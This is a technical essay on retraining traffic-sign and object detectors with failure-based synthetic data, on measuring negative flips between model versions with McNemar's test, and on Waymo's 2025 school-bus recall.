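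The search times are more informative. Finding the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped a fourth search after more than 50 hours. With uniform sampling, halving a detector's failure rate doubles the time it takes to find the same number of failures. If all the searches aimed for the same number of counterexamples and ran at the same speed, the failure rate fell to about 43% of its original level after one cycle, 23% after two and less than 12% after three.

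This estimate avoids the selection effect because each version was tested on newly drawn scenes. It is the paper's best evidence that the later versions were better, at least on scenes from this generator. Dreossi and colleagues describe the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance. Longer searches don't show that the remaining failures are harmless, and adding random scenes might also have made failures harder to find.

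### A car that still hit the obstacle

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests both the perception software and the complete driving system, because detection errors don't always lead to driving errors, as the stop-sign simulations showed.

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia propose a way to focus the search on errors that affect safety. They analyse the driving system twice, first assuming that its network is always right and then that it is always wrong. If the car is safe in both cases, for example because the obstacle is far away, the network's answer makes no difference. If it crashes in both cases, a better network would not help. They therefore search for misread pictures only in situations that are safe when the network is always right and unsafe when it is always wrong.

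They also tried retraining on an emergency braking system in Udacity's driving simulator. The car followed a fixed route and braked whenever the "cow" network detected a cow on the road. The network, this time trained with a standard loss, classified 95% of its test pictures correctly. The search still found obstacle positions, orientations and colours that led to a collision.

The researchers added misclassified pictures to the training set and trained two new networks with different loss functions. Both classified about 92% of the validation pictures correctly, but with both, the car still hit the obstacle in a configuration chosen to cause a crash. The crash happened at a lower speed than before because the new networks recognised the obstacle earlier and the car started braking sooner.

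A lower impact speed is an improvement that a count of collisions would miss. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop. If it starts braking 10 metres before an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. If it starts 14 metres before, the impact speed is about 18 km/h. Similarly, a car that detects a stop sign slightly earlier may still cross the line but will stop a shorter distance past it.

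The experiment is too small to show how much retraining can achieve. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia say they added the pictures from the original test set that the network had misclassified. If that test set was the 200 pictures held back from training, an accuracy of 95% means that only about ten were misclassified. They also report no impact speeds and went through the loop only once. They conclude that retraining on some of these counterexamples may not be enough to eliminate the rest.

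### Newer generators and simulators

Since 2025, researchers have built similar loops with image generators and with simulators that reconstruct real streets. *DualDiff+* (2025) is closest to the 2018 experiment because it also retrains a detector, here one that locates objects in three dimensions. It collects the detector's failures on real driving pictures, uses a vision-language model to find similar scenes, varies their descriptions and generates new training pictures from them.

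This improved performance by 2% over generating pictures from randomly chosen scenes, the kind of control that the 2018 paper lacked. The gain is much smaller than the 14 to 16 points on counterexamples, but the measures are too different to compare directly. The failures came from the evaluation set. If the final scores came from the same set, the new training pictures were tailored to the test, and the 2% may be too optimistic.

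*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a cleaner test design. It trains driving software on 1,000 generated near-accidents and a control group on 1,000 unmodified scenes. One test uses 200 random scenes held out from training, and another uses hard scenes chosen by a separate scoring method rather than by the trained models' failures. The same design would work for a sign detector.

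The method in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds new road users to reconstructions of real streets and retests the driving model after each training round. An updated map of the model's failures then determines which scenes to build next. This keeps training from concentrating on weaknesses that an earlier round has already removed.

Some failures may not be worth learning from. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, a 2026 study of adversarial training for driving software, scenarios that a good driver could have survived produced better results than scenarios without this restriction. *RefineDrive* (2026) searches for a small change in the car's path that would have avoided the failure, and assigns no correction if it finds none. The equivalent for signs would be to leave out pictures in which a van covers the sign so completely that nobody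 could read it, because training on them would reward the detector for guessing.

Image generators also weaken a major advantage of the 2018 method, which was that the correct answer was always known. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used a generator to look for detector failures and found them in 6.58% of its pictures, but some pictures contained unnatural text or objects. Such mistakes matter more for signs, because one wrong digit changes a sign's meaning.

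*Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) generates signs from classes with few real examples. It reports that the generator sometimes added meaningless small print, used the wrong colours, or struggled to fit three digits onto a sign seen at a sharp angle. The researchers used text recognition to find doubtful pictures. But text recognition is also more likely to fail on signs that are hard to read, so a strict filter could remove the pictures most useful for training the detector. The method also selects signs by rarity rather than by whether the detector fails on them.

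Retraining in simulation can greatly change how a car responds to signs. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests 34 kinds of sign in simulated driving. Training on an expert's driving raised one planner's overall score from 5.9% to 72.3%, and the planner then obeyed the sign in 96.6% of runs. Without information about which sign was present, a trained planner scored only 15.4%. The planner thus learned how to respond to signs that were already identified in its input, which doesn't help when the camera system misses a sign.

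## Retraining tested on real road images

Dreossi and colleagues tested their retrained detectors only on images from the generator that had produced the counterexamples. A better test uses real road photographs selected without regard to whether the original detector failed on them. This avoids the selection effect and shows whether retraining on synthetic failures helps on real roads. Three research groups have done this, all with detectors for general objects rather than traffic signs.

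### Altering photographs until the detector fails

All three groups altered real photographs instead of rendering scenes from scratch, so most of each picture stayed real.

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, presented MetaOD, a program that pastes an extra object into a photograph without covering any existing ones. The detector should still find everything it found before. If it misses a cyclist it had found before a car was added elsewhere in the picture, MetaOD records a failure, without needing the correct bounding boxes. Wang and Su tested retraining on SSD MobileNet, a small one-stage detector trained on 900 photographs from the BDD100K driving dataset. MetaOD turned these photographs into 18,707 pictures on which the detector failed, and 900 of those pictures, picked at random, went into the new training set.

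Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, changed an object's appearance but kept its shape. Their program removes the object, fills the gap with background, and redraws the object with a mix of colours and textures from real objects of the same class. It adjusts the mix over ten steps to raise the YOLOv3 detector's loss. One altered stop sign blended into its surroundings, and YOLOv3 no longer found it. People still agreed with the label for 93% of the altered objects, compared with 99% of real ones. The researchers altered one or two objects per training image and trained the detector's last layers further on the original and altered images together.

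In *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, Volk, Müller and colleagues used simulated rain to find conditions in which object detectors fail. Their program estimates the depth of each scene in the KITTI driving dataset, places rain streaks at suitable distances, and draws drops on a virtual windscreen. They tried combinations of rainfall, angle and brightness. In the worst, with 80 mm of rain per hour and a quarter of the normal brightness, average precision fell from 50.4 to 2.9 for Faster R-CNN and from 48.4 to 0.2 for YOLOv3. They then made a rainy copy of each of the 6,800 training images, using settings from the harmful ranges, and retrained both detectors on all 13,600 images. For the final test, they collected 2,062 photographs of real rain from their own drives and from dashcam videos on YouTube.

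The table gives AP or mAP out of 100 on real photographs. The middle column gives scores for an alternative that did not involve looking for failures.

| Test photographs and detector | Real training images only | Alternative without a search | With failure-based images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, SSD MobileNet (MetaOD) | 9.3 | 8.6 (pasted objects, unselected) | 10.5 |
| BDD100K, YOLOv3 (Shetty and colleagues) | 50.7 | – | 51.4 |
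| COCO, YOLOv3 (Shetty and colleagues) | 46.2 | 47.0 (AutoAugment) | 47.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 (Shetty and colleagues) | 74.0 | – | 75.0 |
| Real rain, Faster R-CNN (Volk and colleagues) | 7.5 | 10.2 (random noise) | 11.9 |
| Real rain, YOLOv3 (Volk and colleagues) | 5.2 | 10.3 (random noise) | 12.5 |

Every detector retrained on failures did better on real photographs than the one trained only on real images, but the gains were much smaller than the 14 to 16 points that Dreossi and colleagues measured on counterexamples. On ordinary photographs, no gain exceeded 1.2 points. The gains in rain were larger, probably because the original training images showed only good weather.

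The MetaOD result is the least reliable. The detector was tested on 100 photographs. Before retraining, it was already poor and had gone through its 900 training images more than 10,000 times. The added pictures also kept the labels of the original photographs, so the pasted objects had no bounding boxes and the detector learned to ignore them.

Shetty and colleagues used a stronger control, giving the original detector the same further training on real images only. On BDD100K, mAP rose by 0.7 points when the program searched only for missed objects, but by just 0.1 points when it searched for wrong classes as well. On driving scenes from Chinese cities, which the detector had not been trained on, the gain was 0.4 points.

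In the rain experiment, retraining lowered AP on the dry KITTI test images by 0.5 points for Faster R-CNN and 0.6 for YOLOv3. If AP could be averaged over scenes like an error rate, then by the break-even formula the retrained versions would be better overall once heavy rain made up more than about 10% of driving for Faster R-CNN, or 8% for YOLOv3. Few drivers see that much heavy rain, but missed detections may also be more dangerous in it.

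Choosing a better detector helped about as much as retraining. RRC, a more accurate detector trained without any rain, reached an AP of 13.0 on the rain photographs. Volk and colleagues also report that RRC's correct boxes made up 64% of its correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects combined. If both scores counted the same boxes, its AP would have to be at least about 61. The absolute scores are therefore doubtful, and the comparisons between versions are more informative.

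### Is it the failures that help, or just the extra images?

MetaOD included a control that the 2018 experiment lacked, a set of pictures added without checking whether the detector failed on them. Adding 900 of these pictures, which had objects pasted into them, lowered mAP from 9.3 to 8.6, while adding 900 that the detector had failed on raised it to 10.5. This supports the idea that failures are especially useful for training, but the evidence is limited because the test set had only 100 photographs.

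The other two experiments suggest that much of the benefit doesn't require a search. Training on copies with random noise, which doesn't look like rain, produced 62% of the gain for Faster R-CNN and 70% for YOLOv3. Volk and colleagues did not test rainy copies with settings from the full range, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from focusing on the harmful settings.

On COCO, AutoAugment's general image alterations did almost as well as four rounds of searching and retraining. But combining AutoAugment with one round of altered objects raised mAP to 47.8, so the altered objects added an improvement that AutoAugment alone did not provide.

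In *Causal Scene BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022) examined whether it helps to know why the detector fails. They trained a masked language model, a network that learns to fill in gaps in a sequence, on descriptions of driving scenes instead of sentences. The model changes one item in a scene, such as the weather or the type of a vehicle, to something plausible, and the simulator renders both the original and the changed scene. If the same change makes detection much worse in many scenes, it points to a group of scenes on which the detector performs poorly.

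Across 10,000 scenes, 24.4% of the changes involving one type of bicycle had a large effect on the detector's score, compared with 1.0% for a Mercedes. Dark, cloudy weather also ranked high, but the detector handled such scenes well, so the ranking needs checking.

The researchers then added scenes from the difficult groups to a training set of 10,000. Adding 250 scenes from one difficult group improved detection on ordinary scenes as much as adding 20,000 random ones. For comparison, they collected scenes on which the detector scored badly for any reason, which is closer to counterexample-guided retraining. Adding these scenes raised AP for bicycles from below 30 to about 43, while adding scenes with bicycles and the other difficult vehicles raised it above 50. The two methods performed about equally on ordinary scenes, but the scenes chosen only for low scores worked better on cars seen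 from unusual angles.

All training and test images came from the CARLA simulator, so the experiment provides no evidence about real photographs. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet apply the method to real images, because it needs full control over the scene. Its output could still be useful outside the simulator, since a developer who learns that bicycles are a problem can look for more photographs of them.

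### Generated images of rare signs

The closest experiment for sign detectors is in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, which adds signs from rare classes to TT100K, a dataset of Chinese street scenes. Its image generator repaints a real sign as one from a rare class while keeping the original angle, lighting and background.

The researchers trained a YOLO26 detector on real images alone, or on real images plus added rare signs. They added the signs by pasting them in, by pasting them in and blending them with the background, or by repainting them with the generator. They did this with 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the real training images, and tested on real photographs containing 84 signs from 19 rare classes.

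Compared with training on real images alone, adding the generated signs multiplied AP for the rare signs by 1.23 to 7.40. The largest factor came from a low baseline, with only 10% of the real images. Because AP can't exceed 1, that baseline was at most 0.14. Simple pasting did even better with the same 10%. With 20% of the real images, however, AP was about 0.28 with generated signs and 0.18 with the better pasting method.

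With all the real images, the generator's lead over pasting shrank to 0.022, or roughly two of the 84 signs. When each class counted equally, the lead was 0.122, and the researchers conclude that the generator helps most with the hardest classes. But some classes have only one sign in the test, and detecting it can raise the average over 19 classes by 0.053, so even the larger lead could come from two or three signs. The 16 training runs also allow only one for each combination of method and amount of data.

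The generated signs did not noticeably harm results for the 14 common classes. With all the real images, AP for these classes was between 0.954 and 0.970 for every training method.

The comparison with real images alone also favours the generator, which was trained on about 1.67 million sign images that the mapping company AMAP had collected. The detector trained on real images alone did not have these images, so some of the gain may come from additional real data, passed on through the generator. The researchers also limited the test to classes that the generator could already draw.

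Other work on signs offers weaker evidence. *Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition with Tailored Data Augmentation* (2024) describes about a million training images made from 220 pictures of Kazakh signs and 20 backgrounds. In many of the images, vehicles or trees partly cover the sign. A YOLOv8 model trained on them recognised signs more accurately than one trained on GTSRB. But GTSRB contains cropped images of German signs, so the improvement could be partly or wholly due to the country and the type of image rather than the method.

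*DriveQA* (2025) tests whether models can answer questions about signs. Training on synthetic images raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model, from 53.2% to 57.7% on 1,303 real Mapillary images. The model chose answers and did not have to draw boxes around signs, so the result shows better understanding of signs rather than better detection.

None of these studies searched for scenes in which a sign detector fails, retrained the detector on them, and compared its performance before and after retraining on unselected street photographs. The direct evidence for sign detectors therefore covers only rare classes, and expectations about glare, dirt or partly hidden signs are based mainly on results for other objects.

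World models, which generate whole driving videos, may be able to supply more examples of rare objects. *M4World* (2026) reports that adding 500 generated clips of trucks carrying trees to 50,000 real clips raised a detector's recall for these trucks from 1.0% to 69.7% without lowering its mAP on the regular test set. The conclusion presents this as a representative case but doesn't specify whether the test trucks were filmed or generated. If the same model generated them, the detector may have learned how trucks look in that model's videos.

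### Why rendered images differ from real ones

Rendered images lack some of the effects of a real camera. They may also lack dirt and show the wrong mix of signs, distances and weather. A detector trained on such images may rely on features that real roads don't have. Sielemann and colleagues warn that networks trained on pasted signs can learn to recognise the edges of the pasted area, and that clean signs make the task too easy.

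To make synthetic signs more realistic, they trained a generative network on more than 200 worn signs and used it to add dirt, scratches and faded colours. They then rendered the signs in varied light, often with a tree that could cast a shadow, and simulated effects such as motion blur. They compared the resulting dataset with GTSRB and with CATERED, a synthetic dataset made in CARLA. The table shows how accurately a classifier identified cropped signs.

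| Training images | Tested on real signs (GTSRB) | Tested on Sielemann and colleagues' synthetic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Real (GTSRB) | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic (Sielemann and colleagues) | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic (CATERED) | 76.4% | 50.0% |

Training on the newer synthetic images works nearly as well as training on real ones, although the classifier still misreads 1.7% of real signs, about 17 times the 0.1% error rate with real training images. Sielemann and colleagues think the generated wear probably explains the advantage over CATERED, but they did not test the dataset without the wear, and the two datasets also differ in other ways. More accurate lighting made almost no difference. Accuracy on real signs was 98.3% with ray tracing, which follows individual light rays, and 98.2% with a faster method.

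The gap also affects the search for failures. The classifier trained on real signs misread 10.6% of the synthetic ones, although it made almost no errors on GTSRB. Some of those signs may be hard to read because of conditions such as heavy shadow, but the classifier may have misread others only because it was never trained on rendered images. A search in a simulator would count both as counterexamples, and a developer could spend much of the retraining on fixing problems that don't exist on the road. Sielemann and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for synthetic test images than for synthetic training images.

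### Ways to reduce the gap

The simplest remedy is to mix synthetic and real images, but there is no established ratio. MetaOD and the rain experiment used one synthetic image for each real one, while M4World used one generated clip for every hundred real clips. Resnick and colleagues found that the share of difficult scenes in the training set mattered more than their number, though only in simulation. More synthetic content isn't always better. On PASCAL VOC, altering one object per image raised mAP by a point, but altering two produced no gain. Shetty and colleagues suspect that the second object often didn't fit the scene, because many of these photographs contain only one object.

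Another remedy, domain adaptation, makes synthetic images, or a network's internal representation of them, more like real ones. The sign generator does this by taking colours from the original sign, so a sign repainted at dusk has the colours of dusk. Without this step, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose from 4.2 to 9.7. *InstaDrive* (2026) uses CARLA only to lay out rare events, such as sudden braking, and produces the images with a video generator.

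However, training images that look more realistic to people don't always train a detector better. In the TT100K experiment, blending pasted signs into the background should have made them look more natural, but average AP on 12 rare classes was 0.481 with blended signs, 0.606 with signs pasted in without blending, and 0.770 with generated signs. A remedy should therefore be judged by the detector's accuracy on real photographs.

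Developers can avoid the gap by searching recorded driving for failures. Resnick and colleagues describe this as the usual practice for automated vehicles, in which a team examines the failures, groups those with a common cause, and collects and labels more images of the same kind. The images are real, but people have to find the causes and draw the boxes.

The method works best for conditions that are fairly common, such as low sun. For rare signs, it soon runs out of examples. Of the 184 sign classes in 9,050 annotated TT100K images, 83 appear fewer than ten times. Collecting 100 examples of a class that appears five times would take about 181,000 such images. Generated signs can fill this gap in the training set, but developers still need real examples in the test set to find out whether the new version is better.

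## Comparing model versions in the laboratory and on public roads

Even when a developer has enough real photographs to test two versions of a sign detector, the new version may find more signs overall but miss some that the old one found. To judge the update, the developer has to compare the two versions sign by sign, and then check whether the car also drives better.

### The same gain, with and without new errors

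Imagine a test with 1,000 signs, of which the old version gets 900 right and the new one 920. Two very different updates could produce this gain:

- Update A corrects 20 of the old version's 100 errors and makes no new ones.
- Update B corrects 90 of the 100 errors but gets 70 signs wrong that the old version got right. These 70 signs are negative flips.

McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two classifiers on the same examples, uses only the signs that one version classifies correctly and the other does not. If the versions were equally accurate in general, each of these signs would be as likely to be a fix as a new error, like a coin toss. Update A's result is equivalent to 20 heads in 20 tosses. The probability of a result this one-sided, in either direction, is 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about two in a million. Update B's result is equivalent to 90 heads in 160 tosses, and a split at least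 this uneven happens about 13% of the time.

When there are more than a few dozen differences, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

statistic = (fixes − new errors)² / (fixes + new errors)

If the versions are equally accurate, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 20 | 90 |
| New errors | 0 | 70 |
| Statistic | 20 | 2.5 |
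| Probability if the versions are equally accurate | 0.0002% | 13% |
| Approximate 95% range for the true gain | 1.1 to 2.9 points | −0.5 to 4.5 points |

The results are therefore strong evidence that update A improved the model, but weak evidence that update B did. A test that used only the totals of 900 and 920, as if they came from two separate sets of signs, would give a probability of about 12% for both updates.

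An update can be significantly more accurate overall and still introduce dangerous errors. If update B were tested on 10,000 signs and produced 900 fixes and 700 new errors, the statistic would be 25, which is strong evidence that its average accuracy is higher. The new errors would be on 7% of the signs, all of which the old version read correctly. If many of these were stop signs and most of the fixes were parking signs, the developer should probably reject the update.

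The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent. A video with 1,000 frames of 50 signs counts as closer to 50 independent observations than 1,000, because a model that fails on one frame tends to fail on the next. False detections need a separate comparison, for instance image by image, because they don't correspond to any real sign.

### How often updates cause negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports negative flips in image classifiers trained on ImageNet as a share of all test images. In the table, the share of fixes follows from the change in error and the share of negative flips.

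| Update | Error, old | Error, new | Fixes | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.39% | 6.44% |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 9.28% | 4.89% |
| Twice as many training images per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 8.91% | 3.98% |

In the first row, which serves as a baseline, training the same network again on the same images barely changed the error rate. Yet more than 6% of the images went from wrong to right, and more than 6% went from right to wrong. The second network got 21% of the first network's failures right (6.39 / 30.24) although it was no better overall, which shows how large the selection effect can be when developers test a new version on the old one's failures.

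Starting from the old network's parameters instead of random ones did not prevent negative flips either. Giving more weight in training to images the old network had classified correctly reduced negative flips only from 6.44% to 5.72%, and it made them more frequent on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

Yan and colleagues had more success with a method they call focal distillation, which adds a term to the training loss:

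loss = ordinary loss + (α + β × c) × distance between the old and new outputs

Here c is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the new network is trained to match the old one's outputs on every image, with six times as much weight on images the old one classified correctly. This reduced negative flips to 2.35% when the same network was trained again, and to 2.92% when a larger network replaced it.

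The method also prevented some improvements. With the larger network, the error rose from 25.85% to 26.53%, which means that fixes fell from 9.28% to 6.63% of images. The developer gives up 2.65 points of fixes to avoid 1.97 points of negative flips, which is worthwhile only if a new error is at least 1.35 times as harmful as an old one that remains. A new error may well be that much more harmful for a driver who has learned which signs the car reads reliably.

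Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced negative flips to 1.70% and also lowered the error, but it takes 16 times as much computing.

Later studies found the same problem in other settings. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of negative flips when developers train a new version on the old data plus new examples, as in counterexample-guided retraining. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, found more negative flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old one. Small gains are common in retraining experiments with detectors, so comparing averages may hide many changes there too.

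Adding classes can also cause negative flips. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, 8.05% of the test images from the original classes became negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes this to a change in the margin, the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Adding classes tends to reduce the margin, so a slight change in the network can overturn even a confident answer. A developer who adds a country's signs to a detector should therefore test the existing classes again.

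Predicting which examples will flip seems to be difficult. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals available while a language model is running and found none that works in general. It also defines the negative flip rate as a share of the answers that the old model got right. Update B's rate would be 7.8% by this definition (70 of 900) and 7.0% by Yan and colleagues' definition (70 of 1,000), so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

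### Updates that lose robustness

A new version can also be vulnerable on images where the old one resisted attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip. They compared seven published image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, and numbered them from least to most robust. They tested the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and computed a new attack for each model. The attack could change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

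When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips. The next table shows the counts for two of these updates, out of 2,000 test images, and the results of applying McNemar's formula to them.

| Update | Error under attack, old | Error under attack, new | Images gained | Images lost | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 to model 5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 144 | 126 | 1.2 |
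| Model 1 to model 7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 214 | 65 | 79.6 |

The test provides almost no evidence that model 5 is more robust than model 3, although the first update appears to be a small improvement. The second update is clearly an improvement, but it also lost 65 images. Some of the losses may come from the attack rather than the models, because the search may have missed a successful attack on the old model. Running the attack twice on the same model, with different random starting points, would show how often this happens.

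Angioni and colleagues then tried to reduce the losses. Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, continues training the new model on attacked images. One term in the loss function keeps the model's outputs close to those it gave before this training. Another pulls them towards the old model's outputs, but only on attacked images that the old model classified correctly. The table shows the results for replacing model 2 with model 5.

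| Version | Clean error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15.48% | – | 44.05% | – |
| New model, unchanged | 12.89% | 3.27% | 40.65% | 5.25% |
| With positive-congruent training | 5.35% | 1.12% | 84.05% | 40.35% |
| With robustness-congruent training | 11.81% | 2.27% | 40.45% | 4.85% |

Positive-congruent training, in this case with Yan and colleagues' focal distillation, gave by far the best results on clean images but removed most of the robustness. A developer who tested the versions only on clean images, even sign by sign, would have chosen the most vulnerable one.

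Robustness-congruent training avoided this damage but hardly reduced robustness negative flips. Across the ten updates tested, they fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 images. The method helped more on clean images, where negative flips fell by an average of one percentage point while the error under attack rose by only 0.29 points. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the problem without eliminating it.

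These models differ in architecture and training, so replacing one with another is a bigger change than retraining a single detector. The pictures were also much smaller than road images, and the attacks did not use stickers. The experiment shows that average robustness can rise while the model becomes vulnerable on particular images, but we can't infer from it how often this happens with traffic signs.

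New kinds of attack add to the difficulty. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers the case where researchers publish an attack that works against a model already in use. The developer needs to update the model quickly to resist the new attack without losing protection against earlier ones. After training a sign detector against projected light, for example, the developer would need to repeat the earlier tests with stickers and posters.

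### How to test a retrained sign detector

The developer should set aside a random sample of real scenes before searching for failures. The scenes should come from roads that appear in neither the search nor the training set, because photographs of the same sign from slightly different positions are almost duplicates. Random sampling also avoids the selection effect. If the sample includes extra examples of rare signs, the developer can weight the results to match how often those signs appear in real driving.

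A second set, the regression set, should contain failures from earlier searches, with similar scenes kept out of training. It shows whether old problems return, as some apparently did in the third cycle of Dreossi and colleagues' experiment. Because of the selection effect, a high score on this set doesn't measure overall accuracy. The set should also include important signs that the old version reads correctly, such as stop signs in ordinary daylight. The developer might reject any update that no longer reads one of these signs correctly, unless there is a good explanation.

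The developer also needs to recompute attacks against the new version, taking into account any defence added to it, with the same method and number of attempts as for the old version. Suppose a patch computed on the old version hides a sign from that version in 60% of images and from the new version in 15%. If a patch computed on the new version hides the sign from it in 50% of images, the attack success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, not 45. The old patches are still worth testing because stickers already on signs will stay there after the update.

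This test should also include a control detector trained on additional random scenes, which Dreossi and colleagues' experiment lacked. Yan and colleagues' baseline suggests training several copies of each detector, because differences between copies trained on the same images show how much of the change is due to chance.

If the two versions' results differ as often as in update B, the test also needs about 3,100 signs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points at the usual 5% threshold. If nearly all the differences are fixes, as in update A, about 400 signs are enough. Few datasets contain that many examples of a rare sign, so for rare classes the developer may only be able to rule out large losses.

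A car can drive worse even if its new detector passes all these tests, because the rest of the driving software may react badly to the change. One well-documented recall of driverless taxis in the United States involved a problem that appeared with a software update.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. In Texas, drivers approaching a bus that displays these signals must stop and remain stopped. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo after one of the company's driverless cars passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. At the time, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

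Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

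The feature was older, but Waymo reports that this behaviour appeared only with the August release. It was the equivalent of a negative flip for a whole driving system. The new version mishandled a situation because a change in one part of the software affected another that had previously worked. Testing the sign detector alone would not have revealed the problem, since the car had already recognised that it should yield to the bus.

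Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles (1.9 million km), so a test drive of 100,000 miles would have had only about an 8% chance of including such an incident. Not every illegal passing leads to a citation, so the fault may have been more common. A test that repeatedly presented the software with stopped school buses would still have been much more efficient at finding the fault than ordinary driving.

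Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company decided to issue a formal recall on 2 December. It reported no collisions related to the fault.

### What happened after the update

The incidents continued. On 24 November, NHTSA official Tanya Topka, citing a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 passings, asked Waymo whether it had developed a suitable correction and whether it would stop driving when children were travelling to and from school (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that cameras on Austin's buses had recorded at least 22 passings, the latest on 19 December. Waymo told the newspaper that its performance had improved materially since the update.

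Another incident followed in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

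The November correction may have worked despite this incident, because an update can remove one cause of a dangerous behaviour and leave others in place. The recall concerned a car that wrongly decided it was blocking another vehicle, whereas here a person gave the car wrong information. The result could have been the same for children crossing the road.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and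 had received no citations since March 2026.

The larger number of incidents after the update justifies an investigation, but it does not show that the new version was worse. Comparing the versions requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped school bus. Suppose the old version passed 20 buses in 2,000 encounters and the new one passed 30 in 6,000. The number of incidents would have risen by half, but the rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The period after the update may also have been longer, and schools may have checked their cameras more carefully once the problem was known.

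The lack of citations since March has the same weakness. At the autumn rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, the chance of even three weeks without one would be less than 1%. A long period without citations would therefore be strong evidence of improvement if the cars met as many stopped buses as before and the authorities issued citations as readily. If Waymo avoided school routes at the relevant times, or schools were closed for part of the period, citations would drop even if the software hadn't improved.

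Waymo could make a fairer comparison by replaying recorded encounters through both versions and counting the errors the new version fixes and those it introduces, as in McNemar's test. Recordings would be enough to compare what each version detected, but Waymo would need a closed-loop simulation to compare how the car drives.

### Recognition or planning?

Public records seldom show whether a car failed to recognise something or recognised it and responded wrongly. Waymo's unusually clear explanation of the school-bus fault points to prediction and planning. The January incident is harder to classify because the car's question may mean that it could not tell whether the signals were active, or that the software routinely requests confirmation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

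The records of two other Waymo recalls differ in how clearly they separate detection from the car's response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, so detection had worked at least partly. In the other recall, cars could enter closed construction zones on motorways and continue at speed. NHTSA describes a planned update for both detecting and avoiding such zones, so it is unclear how much detection and avoidance each contributed to the problem.

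This is understandable, since regulators are concerned with what the car does. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) concerns how Waymo's system performs around stopped school buses and whether it can follow the applicable traffic laws. However, these records are a poor source for judging whether retraining a detector helps, because a better detector might have prevented none of the passings caused by the August release.

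None of these Waymo documents attributes an incident to a deliberately altered sign. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the documents concern particular faults, and an investigator who looked only at the car's behaviour might not notice a small sticker. The evidence that altered signs can fool production cars comes from researchers' tests.

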